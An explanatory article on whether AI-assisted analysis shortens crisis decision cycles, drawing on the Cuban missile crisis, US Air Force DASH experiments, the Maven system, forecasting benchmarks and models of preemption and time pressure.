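# AI-assisted analysis and the speed of crisis decisions

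## What is a crisis decision cycle?

A crisis decision cycle is the sequence of steps a government, armed force, security team or financial authority takes from noticing a threat to acting on it and watching the results. A cycle can last minutes or weeks. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work by sorting satellite pictures, summarising reports, flagging odd movements of ships or money, and drafting options. Such software counts as a decision support system as long as a person makes the decision. These institutions now face the practical question of whether AI shortens the cycle and, if so, how that affects escalation, error and restraint.

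Scholars of international politics call a situation a crisis only when decision-makers see a serious threat, have little time and are unsure of the facts. Governments can handle a serious threat through ordinary policy if they have decades to respond, and they can follow rehearsed procedures if time is short but the facts are known. A crisis does not have to end in war. *Back to the Brink*, a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of which involved no violence.

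The cycle begins when someone detects a change, such as an unfamiliar shape in a photograph, an alert from a network sensor or a sudden fall in a bank's deposits. Someone then has to verify that the change is real and not a fault or a hoax. Interpretation is usually harder, because a confirmed fact usually has more than one possible explanation. Missiles under construction, for example, may be meant for attack, for bargaining or for the defence of an ally. Staff draw up options, or courses of action, with the forces each would need and the responses it might provoke. Leaders consult ministries, lawyers and allies. Someone with the authority decides, others carry out the order, and everyone observes the effect, which starts the cycle again. Real cycles are less orderly, and analysts often have to go back and check a fact they had taken for granted when an option looks attractive.

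### Boyd's loop

Military writers usually group these steps into four, known as the "OODA loop": observe, orient, decide and act. The idea comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. "Orient", the least obvious step, means interpreting an observation in light of experience, culture and expectation, so it includes most of what an intelligence analyst does.

Boyd's favourite evidence came from the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots shot down far more MiG-15s than they lost aircraft. He put the ratio at about 11 to 1. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, report that he credited good training, a cockpit with a clear view and an aircraft that could change its manoeuvre quickly. But the example is shaky. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* offers a simpler explanation for the ratio, which is that it was inflated.

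Brown and Osinga regard the popular version of the theory, in which whoever goes round the loop faster wins, as a misreading. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted that reading in the 1990s, when they promised "OODA-loop dominance" in a planning document. Boyd cared more about adaptability than speed, and he held that every successful technique invites a countermove that cancels the first advantage. He never drew the simple four-part circle now used to represent his work. He disliked it because it implies that one part must finish before the next can start, according to Slightly East of New's *How Boyd finally got to the OODA loop* (2020). He produced his own, much more complicated diagram only in the mid-1990s, in his last briefing.

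Applying the loop to a crisis also requires care because the aim differs from that of a dogfight. Boyd wanted to get inside an opponent's cycle and fill it with confusion, fear and disorder until the opponent could no longer cope. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, each side normally needs the other to understand its messages, keep control of its forces and choose to stop. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, saw this on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites on the island. In the transcript at the JFK Library, he urges a course that would give everybody a chance to pull back before it became too hard.

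### Where AI tools enter

AI tools are concentrated in the early stages of the cycle. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed military systems that governments and companies had proposed or were already selling, and sorted their tasks into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness covers mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting anomalies in shipping or financial transactions, and summarising news. Planning covers resupply, pairing weapons with targets, and generating and criticising courses of action. Prediction covers forecasting vehicle maintenance, giving early warning of war, and estimating the odds that a plan will work. Probasco and colleagues are most sceptical about prediction, because human choices are harder to observe and model than weather, and because some uncertainty remains however much data a system has.

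Governments want AI tools to speed up decisions. Japan has set a 2027 target for using AI to make decisions faster, and the US Department of Defense wrote in 2023 of helping leaders "make better decisions faster". But a tool can easily improve either the speed or the quality of decisions without improving the other.

People still consult and decide, at least formally, but AI may change how they do so. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026), a literature review, describes a shift from deliberating to validating options that a machine has generated, which leaves more room for automation bias, the habit of following machine advice even when it is wrong. Consultation also causes delays that faster analysis does little to shorten. President John F. Kennedy complained in a 1962 interview (*Television and Radio Interview*, American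 Presidency Project) that the United States had needed many weeks to answer a Soviet memorandum from the Vienna summit because the State Department had to agree the text with the British, the French and the Germans.

### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict or crisis. HCSS's definition also requires that at least one other state see the change as crossing a threshold. Whether an act escalates therefore depends partly on how others see it, which makes inadvertent escalation possible. Unlike an accident, inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that whoever chose it did not expect others to see as escalatory.

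Kennedy gave an example of how badly a government can misjudge the effect of its own moves. During the Cuban crisis, American aircraft photographed the island from about 200 feet. He said afterwards that nobody would have guessed how much those flights would harass Fidel Castro, who could not tolerate them indefinitely and could not shoot at them without inviting a worse reprisal. Kennedy believed the pressure helped to get Soviet bombers out of Cuba, but it could also have started a fight.

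Crisis stability is a condition in which no side gains by acting first. Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits the first long treatment of the theory to economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If two states have missiles that can destroy each other's missiles but cannot survive an attack, each does better by firing first than by firing second. Even a state that wants peace then has a reason to strike first once it expects the other to attack. Similarly, in a bank run, a depositor who would gladly leave her savings in the bank still gains by withdrawing them before everyone else does. In both cases the danger comes from the reward for acting first, so a shorter decision cycle matters to the extent that it changes that reward or people's beliefs about it.

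### Two clocks

A crisis runs on two clocks. A side's own work sets one of them: how long its people and machines take to detect, verify, interpret and draw up options. Events and opponents set the other: when a missile becomes ready to fire, when a secret leaks, when an intruder reaches the backup servers, when the markets open. Deliberation has to fit into whatever lies between. If D is the time from the first sign to the last useful moment for action, A the time that analysis takes, and E the time needed to consult and to carry out an order, then the time left for deliberation is

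T = D − A − E.

In a hypothetical crisis with a 72-hour deadline, if analysis takes 48 hours and consultation and execution together take 12, leaders have 12 hours to think. If analysis takes only 12 hours, they have 48. Faster analysis of this kind favours restraint, because it gives people time to question the first answer.

The gain depends on D staying constant. If the opponent buys similar tools and can now act within 36 hours, the time for deliberation falls back to 12 hours, and at 24 hours it disappears. Boyd's point about countermoves applies here. In a 2020 statement that Probasco and colleagues reproduce, Australian planners expected that adversaries who embraced AI would have a dramatically shorter decision cycle. A superior who learns that staff now produce an assessment in half a day can also shorten D by expecting an equally quick decision. Leaders may also use the saved hours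 to act sooner instead of deliberating longer.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a good case for studying both clocks because President Kennedy taped his meetings. The tapes are a better guide than the best-known memoir, Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. A historian of the recordings, writing for History News Network, judged the memoir unreliable about what the advisers said.

Detection was the slow step in the Cuban missile crisis. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that American U-2 spy planes flew no photographic missions over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials wanted to avoid setting off the air defences that Soviet crews were installing. A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, analysts had the pictures ready the next day, and the national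 security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Kennedy at 8:45 a.m. on the 16th. Faster image analysis might have saved some hours between the flight and the briefing, but it would not have shortened the six weeks without pictures.

By the end of the first meeting, Kennedy had nearly decided on an air strike. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an attack on the missiles themselves, and he left open only whether to add a wider bombing campaign or an invasion. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, insisted that any strike come before the missiles became operational, though he could not say when that would be. He guessed that the secret would hold for about a week, while Kennedy thought they had two or three days.

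Kennedy and his advisers took four days to choose a response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, kept pressing for a strike. He said it was "now or never" because the missiles would be ready within days, according to the *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* published by Teaching American History. Others had begun to doubt that a strike would end the crisis. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, feared that killing Soviet technicians would force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to respond in kind, with "no sure way of limiting conflict", according to a summary at the National Security Archive.

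On 20 October the National Security Council had written cases for a strike and for a blockade. McNamara argued that a strike would take 800 sorties, kill several thousand Russians, probably lead to an invasion and destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. A blockade would be slow and cause political trouble at home, but it would avoid a sudden blow that might provoke a Soviet reply and lead to general war. Taylor answered that the Soviets would soon camouflage the missiles and that this was the last chance to destroy them. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day, but he chose the blockade and told the military to be ready for a strike within about three days. That evening Taylor told his fellow chiefs, "This was not one of our better days," according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*.

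According to the minutes, intelligence officers told the same meeting that sixteen missiles were already operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. For those sixteen, the deadline that had dominated the first day had passed before Kennedy made his choice, and the settlement was still eight days away. That deadline applied to the air strike, while the blockade had a looser one. Events can therefore set a different deadline for each option, and a group that settles early on one option may mistake its deadline for that of the whole crisis.

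The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* describes a less orderly second week. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a "quarantine". Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the missile sites continued. By the 26th his expectations had swung back towards force, and he told his advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles, but he insisted on giving diplomacy a little longer. That evening Khrushchev offered to settle in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he added a demand that American missiles leave Turkey, and air defences in Cuba shot down a U-2. Kennedy answered the first letter, his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador about the missiles in Turkey, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced the withdrawal. The two governments later set up a direct link, the "hotline", because each had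 struggled to understand the other's intentions. Both wanted this step of the cycle to be faster for the sake of restraint.

Kennedy thought the days of debate had mattered. He said that December that about fifteen advisers had debated for five or six days, often changing their minds, and that a choice in the first 24 hours would probably have been less prudent. He was judging his own success, but the tape of 16 October supports his account of where he started. Having time to debate did not guarantee a good decision, though. In the same interview, he said his advisers had been unanimous and wrong about the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

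The days of debate also did not uncover the most important fact, which was whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. CIA director John McCone admitted on 20 October that nobody knew for certain. The Americans learned only thirty years later that 162 were already there, as a participant recalled in TIME. The debate did improve the advisers' grasp of consequences, and it led them to a first move that left other moves open if they had misjudged the facts.

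People who expect AI to change crises like this one tend to make three claims together: that AI speeds up analysis, that it speeds up decisions, and that faster decisions raise the risk of escalation. Each needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the claim about analysis by timing the work. The claim about decisions depends on how leaders, allies and opponents use the hours saved, and in October 1962 most of the time before the blockade was spent arguing rather than reading photographs. Testing the claim about escalation would require comparing quick and slow decisions under a similar threat, and asking separately whether the quick ones were worse.

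## How much time does AI-assisted analysis save?

AI tools can save a lot of time on a single analytical task. In US Air Force trials, software took seconds to draft tactical plans that took trained people 15 minutes or more. The effect on a whole decision cycle is harder to establish, because analysis is only one part of the cycle and someone usually has to check the software's work.

### The DASH experiments

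Some of the most detailed public timings come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of Air Force experiments. The Air Force ran three in 2025. Software teams built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and pair weapons with targets during an operation.

In the first experiment, crews worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then through a similar one with prototype software, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the crews had already worked through a similar scenario before they got the software.

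The task in DASH-2 was to decide how a given set of aircraft and weapons should strike a given set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference in speed, which is correct for the average time per plan (320 seconds against 0.8). For a commander waiting for a set of options, the wait is about 120 times shorter, falling from 960 seconds to 8.

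Claude added that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he attributed them to developers having only two weeks to build their tools. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the Air Force's official account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the people also produced many unworkable plans.

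Finding subtle errors takes time. The ten AI plans arrived almost 16 minutes before the staff's three, but a reviewer who spent 95 seconds on each of the ten would use up the whole saving. This comparison slightly understates the software's advantage, since human plans need checking too, and a reviewer could pick the three most promising AI plans and spend five minutes on each. But reviewing takes longer as the number of options grows. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is too many for anyone to read in a hurry. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%, but a reviewer would still not have known which ones were invalid.

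DASH-3, which began in September 2025, used harder problems. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled ship adrift, while AI tools worked on the same kinds of problem. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described the machines as up to 90% faster, although a fall from 19 minutes to one is a cut of about 95%. This small mismatch suggests that these are rounded summary figures.

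Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that a plan counted as viable if it could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is a useful but limited test of staff work, because a plan could meet every such constraint and still provoke a response that makes the crisis worse.

The gap between 97% and 48% also needs several qualifications, most of which Ohlund gave in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97% came from one company's tool, the best in the trial, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would have been fairer. The company had also standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into something its software could use, and the time of under a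 minute excludes this work. In a real crisis, the briefing pack may not exist when the problem arrives, or it may change every hour.

The human participants worked under a handicap. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb beforehand and an hour to solve the problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real command systems and their data are secret, everyone used unclassified approximations. The organisers also put the crews under stress, and some people forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Real crises also bring unfamiliar problems and tired staff, so these conditions were partly realistic. But they make it hard to tell how the software would compare with an experienced team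 doing familiar work.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The headline figure does not include the time someone would need to finish them. The organisers saw no hallucinations (plausible but false output) during the trial. However, they added weather effects such as airfield closures by hand, because their simulation could not fully include them, so DASH-3 was a weak test of the sort of mistake Claude had described. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

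The Air Force organised the trials, evaluated the plans and announced the results, and it has an interest in the programme's success. After a follow-up experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). A later DASH experiment put a member of the Space Force in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on the operators' workload (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Ohlund's phrase "decision-making speed" covers both drafting options and choosing among them. The published 2025 figures mostly time the drafting, and a person still has to make the choice.

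### Twenty people and two thousand

A second well-known figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets in images and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the American targeting cell that dealt with urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff to draw on.

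The ratio of 100 measures labour, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats it as a measure of time, stating that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco does not claim this. If the corps matched the older cell's performance, it presumably handled targets at about the same pace with far fewer people.

The figure is uncertain even as a measure of labour. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who hid and shot back, while the corps worked in exercises. Probasco and her colleagues attended one exercise and relied heavily on interviews with people who had helped to build or use the system. The two headcounts may also cover different things. The 20 includes only the people in the corps's targeting cell, not the engineers behind the system, which at least 21 software and AI companies helped to develop. Some of the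 work had probably moved from the headquarters to those companies.

Saved labour can still turn into saved time if a commander keeps the same number of people and has them work on more targets at once. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared the work equally and one person handled each decision, every decision would get 72 seconds. The army could instead keep the smaller staff. Richards and Arrington see an advantage in smaller headquarters, which are easier to disperse and harder to detect, but they warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief.

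Much of Maven's benefit seems to come from speeding up the work before analysis. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, as saying that his people used to spend "like 3 percent" of their time analysing data and 97% collecting it. He was speaking loosely, but an official quoted in the same piece recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Software can also examine material that nobody would otherwise have looked at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. A before-and-after ratio means little for most of those images, because there was no earlier analysis to time.

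### Floods, fires and other civil emergencies

Civil emergency services have used AI for years, but the evidence on time saved is thinner than in the military trials. The broadest recent survey is SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which experts from European science academies wrote for the European Commission. It found that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, in disasters that happen often. AI can analyse satellite and drone images fast enough to assess damaged infrastructure almost in real time, and it can sort large volumes of social media posts for signs of where people need help. It does worse in new situations, in places unlike those in its training data, and where a decision involves a moral trade-off.

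The experts declined to give tools a general maturity score because so much depends on local conditions. A system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another with different sensors and a different history. For the same reason, the time saved at one emergency service would be a poor guide to how much another would save.

Better forecasts save time in a different way, because they can warn officials earlier and leave them longer to act. AI weather models now outperform the best conventional ones on some extreme events, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. If officials learn on Monday instead of Tuesday that a storm will probably hit their coast, they gain a day for evacuation, even if their own analysis is no faster. This gain is easier to put to good use than a faster staff process, because a storm, unlike a human adversary, can't adopt the same tools and speed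 up in response.

Large language models might help with the messier parts of an emergency, such as conflicting field reports, but SAPEA describes the literature on their use in crises as sparse. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes one of the few pilots, an "AI Situation Room" from the humanitarian organisation iMMAP. The system scans many sources, compares the evidence, proposes rival interpretations and gives a confidence level for each, while human analysts check the work at critical stages. Pizzini and colleagues report that it reduced mental overload and made it easier to trace how analysts had reached a judgment, but they give no times and no comparison with a team working without the system. Some features, such as the rival interpretations, could well make analysts slower and more careful.

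### Fast analysis and good analysis

A fast tool can give a clear answer even when the question has no settled answer. SAPEA describes a comparison of two ways to rank communes in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, which aid agencies can use to decide where help should go first. One method starts from theory and combines indicators that experts have chosen, while the other uses a statistical procedure to find patterns in the data. When researchers applied both methods to the same data, many of the communes that ranked as most vulnerable under the first ranked as least vulnerable under the second. No direct measurement of vulnerability exists to show which ranking was right. An agency that used only one method would not see that the other disagreed.

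Forecasting allows a better test, because each question eventually has a known answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

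The summer difference is far too small to show that either people or machines did better. Its p-value is 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The difference and its p-value imply a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. Either people or machines could therefore have a modest advantage, but nothing close to the old 20-point gap.

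The choice of program matters a good deal, and a ministry that buys an average forecasting tool should not expect it to be as accurate as the ten best. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another comparison, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputed the claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that such tests rely on short-term questions and that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In its example, a question about the US Federal Reserve, the company's forecasters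 barely changed their estimate because the Fed had given no signal, and they turned out to be right. Good Judgment also cited the large leads of the Metaculus professionals, but on Wilson's figures those leads had disappeared by spring 2026.

The objection about the type of question seems stronger than the one about the score. Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen. Leaders in a crisis also need to know what would happen if they bombed the missile sites, or if they sent ships instead. They will make only one of those choices, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. The opponent may also be trying to mislead the forecaster, which is less of a problem with many ordinary tournament questions. The 2026 results weaken the earlier case for scepticism about machine prediction in general. They support using AI to estimate quickly whether a government will fall by June, for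 example, but offer less support for relying on it to predict how that government would answer an ultimatum.

The evidence on quality is weaker still for targeting. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, apparently because analysts can review the software's labels quickly and easily in the same system. That would follow if analysts reviewed the labels as carefully at the higher speed, but a description of the interface can't show that they do.

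### The rest of the cycle

Suppose that a decision cycle lasts 24 hours and that analysis takes 8 of them. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, those 8 hours become 0.08 hours, or just under five minutes. The other 16 hours remain. If C is the length of the original cycle, A the time for analysis and s the factor by which analysis speeds up, the new cycle lasts

C − A + A/s = 24 − 8 + 8/100 = 16.08 hours.

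A hundredfold gain in analysis has made the whole cycle about a third shorter. Computer engineers know the same rule as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The returns fall away quickly:

| Speed-up of analysis | Time for analysis | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 2 times | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 times | 48 minutes | 16.8 hours |
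| 100 times | 4.8 minutes | 16.08 hours |

Increasing the speedup from tenfold to hundredfold saves only another 43 minutes. If the faster tool makes more errors and its output takes an extra hour to check, the full cycle takes longer than it would with the slower tool.

The time saved depends heavily on how much of the cycle is analysis. If analysis takes 20 of the 24 hours, the same hundredfold gain cuts the cycle to 4.2 hours. This helps explain why commanders can report dramatic gains in targeting, as they did in the 2026 war with Iran, while a cabinet with similar software might notice much less. Finding and checking targets makes up much of the remaining work once a government is at war and has settled its rules for strikes, whereas a cabinet deciding whether to enter the war has a great deal to do besides analysis.

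The time saved also depends on which part of the work the software speeds up. If Cukor's rough split held for the 8 hours in the example, people would spend about 7 hours 46 minutes collecting data and 14 minutes thinking about it. A tool that only did the thinking could save no more than 14 minutes. Drafting options may be a similarly small part of planning. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing that step instantly would save less than 8% of the time. The Air Force could automate other steps too, and Ohlund's team intends its tools to become parts of a larger system.

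Consultation, legal review, talks with allies and domestic politics take up much of the remaining time, and the case for a large saving there is weaker. These decisions often depend on knowledge of institutions and shifting power relations that SAPEA doubts AI can supply. Richards and Arrington make a similar distinction within a military headquarters. They want AI to shrink the part that produces information but leave the part that coordinates and takes responsibility for it largely intact.

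Some of this work could still go faster. Before American officers can share intelligence with an ally, they have to work out what the disclosure rules allow, which is notoriously slow. Maven now includes a language model that helps users search those rules, and CSIS thinks that automating even part of the process could make sharing noticeably faster. A quick tool can also answer a minister's question during a meeting instead of the next morning. But a leader who receives thirty options instead of three may want more time to discuss them.

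None of these studies timed a cabinet or a head of government. The DASH trials timed battle managers working on tactical problems, and Probasco counted the people in a targeting cell. The Cuban missile crisis gives a rough sense of how much time faster analysis could save a government. Analysis of the photographs took about one of the six days between the U-2 flight and Kennedy's choice of a blockade, so instant analysis would have shortened that period to about five days.

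The 16 hours in the earlier example can still shrink. Officials who have a finished analysis after five minutes can decide to call fewer allies, or to ask the lawyers for an opinion afterwards. The cycle could then become far shorter than the software alone would make it, because officials would spend less time on consultation and review.

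## Why can a shorter cycle lead to acting too soon?

A shorter decision cycle leads to premature action when officials save time by skipping a check that could have changed their minds. Action is premature if useful evidence was still within reach, regardless of how fast officials moved. A government can deliberate for a week and still act too soon if it strikes the night before a decisive photograph is due. Acting after one minute is not premature if another minute would have brought nothing new.

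### The value of waiting

Suppose officials receive a warning and can either act on it at once or wait. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, L the loss from delay if it is real, and M the harm of acting on it if it is false. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)M. Acting now is right only if pL is larger than (1 − p)M, which rearranges to

p > M/(L + M).

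If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a mistaken action would do nine times as much harm as a delay, and falls to 10% if the delay would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken action. Nobody can measure either loss for a nuclear attack, but the rule helps to show what advisers disagree about when one wants to act and another wants to wait.

Doctors face the same choice with a patient who may or may not be ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one she should treat at once, and in between she should test first. A test is useful only if its result could change the probability enough to change whether she treats. The National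 Academies give the example of an exercise test after which the chance of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Many doctors would think this test hardly worth doing for a diagnosis, because the disease is likely either way.

With a rare threat, a second test can matter a great deal. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 cases a warning system examines is a real attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, the numbers work out as follows:

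| | Real attacks | Harmless cases | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| After a second, independent alarm | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Ten out of eleven of the detector's alarms are false, even though it sounds reliable, because harmless cases far outnumber real threats. A government that acts only when a threat is at least 90% likely should wait after one alarm and act after a second, which raises the probability to just above 90%. If the second check finds nothing, the probability drops back to 0.1%.

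This works only if the second check is independent, meaning it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. If both checks rely on the same satellite feed, or if two analysts put the same data into the same AI model, an error in one will usually recur in the other and p will stay near 9%. A partly independent check that catches half of the false alarms raises p only to about 16%. Fast AI tools make it easier to mistake dependent checks for independent ones, because an office can collect five confirmations in a minute that all rely on one misread image.

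The result also depends on what officials believed beforehand. If they already thought an attack had a 10% chance, a single alarm from the same detector would raise their estimate to about 92%, which is over the threshold. The same alarm can therefore justify an action in a tense week that it would not have a month earlier. If officials' initial fear was exaggerated, the estimate they reach after the alarm will be too high as well.

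Speed affects the threshold mainly through L. If a check takes five minutes and the last useful moment for action is half an hour away, the government loses almost nothing by waiting, and the threshold is close to 100%. If the opponent's missiles could land in four minutes, it might lose everything by waiting for the same check. The threshold therefore falls as opponents get faster, but a government can keep it high by verifying faster. A government that saves time by skipping verification ends up acting at 9% on a decision that called for 90%.

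Designers of warning systems face a related trade-off. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, guarding against one usually means accepting more of the other. AI could reduce both errors by telling planes from seagulls more accurately, but greater speed alone would leave the trade-off unchanged.

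### Fear of the other side's fear

In a confrontation, the chance of an attack depends on what the government itself does, because the opponent is making the same calculation about a possible attack by the government. The discussion so far has left this out.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight that neither wanted. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or expects him to. Schelling called the result a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side adds its fear of the other's fear.

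A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two identical states each see a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, and a 45% chance that it will never strike first. In the remaining 45% of cases, the other state is nervous and will strike if it thinks the risk of being attacked exceeds a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The initial 10% risk is enough to trigger a strike in a tenth of the nervous cases, which adds 4.5 points. The new risk of 14.5% triggers a few more, and the estimate eventually settles at about 18%.

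Now suppose faster weapons and staff work make waiting more dangerous, so every trigger point falls by half. The same reasoning then ends at 55%. Neither state has become more hostile, and the chance of an unprovoked attack is still 10%. Real governments don't reason through so many rounds, and a telephone call between leaders could interrupt the process at any point. Still, the model shows why a modest change in the reward for going first can have a large effect on preemption.

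Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared a surprise nuclear attack. In a 1981 speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it his service's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. An intelligence service with those instructions will report many false alarms. By the autumn of 1983, some senior figures in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared that NATO would use its exercises as cover for a first strike. An American review board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The Soviet Union did not attack, so fear of this kind can last for years without leading to preemption.

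The idea of a "flash war" extends this argument to machines that react to each other. Trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, and they have sometimes driven prices down before anyone could step in. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock exchanges have circuit breakers that take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, while battlefields have nothing similar. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a competition in which each side has to go faster to keep up with the other, until their interactions are too quick for people to control.

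The comparison with markets is weaker where the weapons are slow. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, however fast the software on either side is. The comparison fits better in cyber operations or short-range air defence, where human decisions are often the slowest part. The comparison also assumes that software acts on its own. With a decision support system, a person can still stop the exchange if she has enough time to notice that something is wrong.

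AI might also change the reward for striking first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which now deter attack because they are hard to find. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such a search. He may well be right about the submarines, but Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. This fits Schelling's argument, which depends on what each side believes.

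### Deadlines and stress

The act-or-wait rule assumes that people use the time they have to weigh their options. Experiments suggest that pressure often prevents this. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave about a hundred students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they looked at the options less systematically. Keinan set no time limit, so stress alone was enough to produce the effect.

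In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under mild time pressure worked faster. Under heavier pressure, people also looked at less of the information and switched to simpler rules. This was often sensible, because in the researchers' computer simulations a simple rule that a person had time to finish could beat a thorough one that the deadline cut off. Simplifying is most dangerous when people skip the information that would have exposed a false alarm.

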